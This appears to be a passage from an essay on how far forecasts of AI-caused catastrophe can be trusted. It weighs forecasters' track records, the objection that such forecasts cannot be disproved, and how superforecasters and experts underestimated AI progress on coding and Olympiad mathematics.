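We could trust forecasters' judgement if they had a record of being right about similar risks, but a record for rare events takes a very long time to build. Imagine 100 unrelated disasters, to each of which one forecaster gives a 1% chance and another gives 0.1%. The chance that none of them happens is 37% if the first forecaster is right and 90% if the second is. If none happened, that would therefore favour the second forecaster by a factor of only about 2.5, although their estimates differ by a factor of ten. For human extinction, the record could never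 include even one occurrence, because nobody would be left to observe it.

In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute makes the related objection that scientific claims must be open to disproof. If humanity reaches 2100 safely, that will not disprove an earlier estimate of a 20% chance of disaster. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) likewise notes that there is no scientific method for determining the odds.

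The most important reply is that a government cannot avoid judging the risk. Suppose a safety measure is worth adopting only if the chance of catastrophe is above 1%. A government that rejects it because the estimates are unreliable is acting as though the chance were below 1%, and it has no better evidence for that than its critics have for 5%. If the government states its estimate, others can at least challenge it.

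A wide range of estimates can also be enough for a decision. Participants in the structured debate gave estimates from 0.12% to 20%, but a precaution that is worthwhile at 0.1% is worthwhile at all of them. Insider.gr cites the researcher Molly Kinder's remark that societies regularly go to great lengths to avoid risks that are both less likely and less harmful than the one the superforecasters describe. The range is too wide to settle whether to take a measure as drastic as banning AI research, which might be clearly right at 20% and clearly wrong at 0.12%.

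Defenders of forecasting add that superforecasters have done well on elections, wars and other events that had no exact precedent. This is a fair answer to the objection that forecasting requires many nearly identical cases. But most of those questions were resolved within about a year, so Carlsmith's doubt about whether short-range success carries over to long-range questions also applies to them.

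Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should treat the difference between 2.4% and 5% as meaningful, but their argument does not show that the risk is small, and it applies equally to confident claims that people will keep control. Surveys are good evidence that many informed people consider the danger serious and that people still disagree about it after long discussion, but they are weak evidence of how large the danger is.

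### Forecasters' record on AI progress

These forecasters have a track record on only one relevant subject, the pace of AI progress, and it is poor. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

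The superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did and also gave lower estimates of the danger. Some of them probably underestimated the danger too. For example, a forecaster might put the risk of catastrophe at 2.4% because she thinks superintelligence has a 24% chance of arriving this century and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. If she learns that it is certain to arrive this century, her estimate should rise to 10%.

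The sceptics in the structured debate thought there was about a 90% chance that powerful AI would be developed. If they were certain of it, their estimate of the risk would rise only from 0.12% to 0.13%. Their optimism depends on how they expect people to respond to powerful AI, and benchmark scores can't show that expectation to be wrong.

People who underestimate AI also underestimate what it can do for safety. Someone who did not expect AI to excel at mathematics by 2025 would probably not have expected AI agents to beat human researchers at correcting alignment failures in small models a year later. The progress in mathematics might make her more worried about control, while the alignment result might make her less worried. In the tournament, the institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on short-range questions and how much long-run risk they expected, so short-range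 accuracy is no reason to trust one side's risk forecasts over the other's.

Faster progress would still leave people less time to prepare, which is a reason to raise the estimates somewhat. The increase might be about twofold, because the panel's estimates roughly doubled when it assumed rapid progress. That would take the median superforecaster's estimate from 2.4% to about 5%, which is still less than half of what the tournament's AI experts estimated in 2022.
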